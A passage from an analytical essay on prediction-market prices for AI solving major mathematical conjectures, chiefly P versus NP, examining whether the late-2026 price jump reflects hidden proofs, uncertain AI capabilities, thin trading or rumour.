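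Here is the same check on contracts from June, including Manifold prices that CoinRithm recorded for whether AI would solve one of 129 major conjectures:

| Contract | Before 2027 | Before 2028 | Before 2028 at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, one of 129 conjectures, June | 20.7% | 51.2% | 48% |
| Manifold, any Millennium Prize problem, June | 13% | 42% | 32% |
| Kalshi, award of a Millennium Prize, June | 3% | 13% | 8% |
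| Kalshi, P versus NP, 25 November | 16% | just over 50% | 85% |

The June prices implied that the daily chance would rise, which is reasonable if AI keeps improving. A low early price also makes sense for the Clay contract that Solflare lists, because an award comes years after a proof. The November prices implied that the daily chance of settling P versus NP would drop to about a third of its level at New Year.

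A trader who found that implausible could have bought Yes on the 2028 deadline for about 50 cents and No on the 2027 deadline for 84. The pair costs $1.34 and pays $2 if the solution comes during 2027 and $1 otherwise, so the trader is in effect paying 34 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the solution comes that year. If the problem had the same chance of being solved each day while it remained open, that contract would be worth 69 cents if the 16% was right and 44 cents if the 50% was right.

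Mowshowitz thought 16% was "not impossible" but too high. He had no strong opinion on the 2028 price, but thought the prices for solutions before 2029, 2030 and 2035 made no sense and were too low. His description of the jump as an overreaction therefore needs some qualification, especially since he also thought the price should have been above 5% before the jump.

### What could justify a high near price

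A constant rate is only an assumption, and there are at least two sensible reasons to drop it.

Somebody may already have had a proof. An 11% chance that a finished proof existed and would come out before New Year, plus a small constant daily chance of a new one, reproduces both the 16% and the 50%. The companies had not held their other proofs for long. Alpöge announced his proof four days after the last date on his timeline, and OpenAI's Unique Games paper is dated 13 days before its release. A company might withhold an algorithm that breaks encryption, but it would have less reason to keep a proof that P ≠ NP secret, because such a proof would not break anything.

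Traders may also have been unsure whether current methods could solve the problem. Suppose there was a 52% chance that they could, in which case a solution would take 100 days on average, and a 48% chance that nobody would solve it for decades. The chance of a solution would then be 16% before 2027 and 51% before 2028. Each month without a solution would be evidence that current methods could not solve the problem, so the daily chance of one would fall.

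This could reflect one undecided trader or a divided market. If the price is an average of beliefs weighted by money, as in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, half the money could have come from people who shared Aaronson's feeling and half from people who agreed with Fortnow.

Prices for later deadlines would help tell the two explanations apart. With a hidden proof and a constant chance of a new one, the price for a solution before 2030 should be about 82%. If the problem is either within reach or hopeless, the price should stay near 52%. Mowshowitz's complaint that prices for distant deadlines were too low fits the second explanation better.

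But that pattern implies that the limits of AI in November 2026 will last for decades. Later models may be able to solve problems that current ones can't, and people are putting more effort into this one. In a comment on Aaronson's blog, the mathematician Pace Nielsen pointed to a website where volunteers contribute money and AI agents to a joint search for a proof that P ≠ NP. Unless traders were as pessimistic as Fortnow about what future models could do, the prices for distant dates should have been well above the price for 2028, and Mowshowitz's criticism of them looks right.

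### Thin trading, waiting, rumour or real news

The wait for payment could distort the 2028 price by only about five percentage points, so it explains little of the roughly 35-point gap between 50% and 85%.

Thin trading is harder to rule out. The Patrick McKenzie post that drew attention to the jump gives two prices for the 2028 deadline but no volume, spread or number of traders. The mismatch between the prices for the two deadlines is some evidence of neglect, as with the FrontierMath contracts, because anyone who believed in a roughly constant rate would have wanted to make the pair of trades described above. But without the spread, nobody can tell whether traders could have made that profit in practice.

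Whether the price was reasonable also depends on the contract's rules. If the contract required publication in a journal, as some Riemann markets did, a price of 16% with 37 days left would be hard to defend even if a proof already existed. Mowshowitz took the contract to require a solution verified by the deadline. The Lean community certified the Riemann proof within a day, so 37 days would be enough for that kind of check.

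The effects of real news and rumour are the hardest to separate, because the two arrived together. The VP ≠ VNP and matrix multiplication proofs alone would justify a large rise, since specialists had expected results of that kind to be nearly as hard as P versus NP. The rumours could have pushed the price further, or the same traders could have reacted to both. Two prices a week apart cannot show which mattered more. Daily prices would help a little by showing whether most of the rise came before or after 23 November, but the alarm on social media had already started that day.

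A rumour can also keep a price high by deterring sellers. Someone who thinks the chance of a solution before 2027 is 6% and bets against it at 16% expects to lose money if more than about one buyer in nine already knows of a proof. Kalshi's rules for the Millennium Prize contract, as Solflare reproduces them, bar anyone with material non-public information from trading, but a seller cannot check whether a buyer has such information.

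Employees of AI companies know what their models have already proved, but not necessarily what they will prove next. Basu and Sabin report that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote on 24 November that one of that week's results was of a kind he "never thought" he would see in his lifetime.

Later prices would be more informative about the effect of the near deadline. When Fortnow wrote on 3 December, there was still no public proof and 29 days were left in the year. If the chance of an announcement was the same each day, the 16% should have fallen to about 13% by then because less time was left. A faster fall would suggest that buyers had been counting on an announcement within days. If the price was still 16% and trading was active, traders had become more hopeful, but if hardly anyone was trading, the price could have been out of date.
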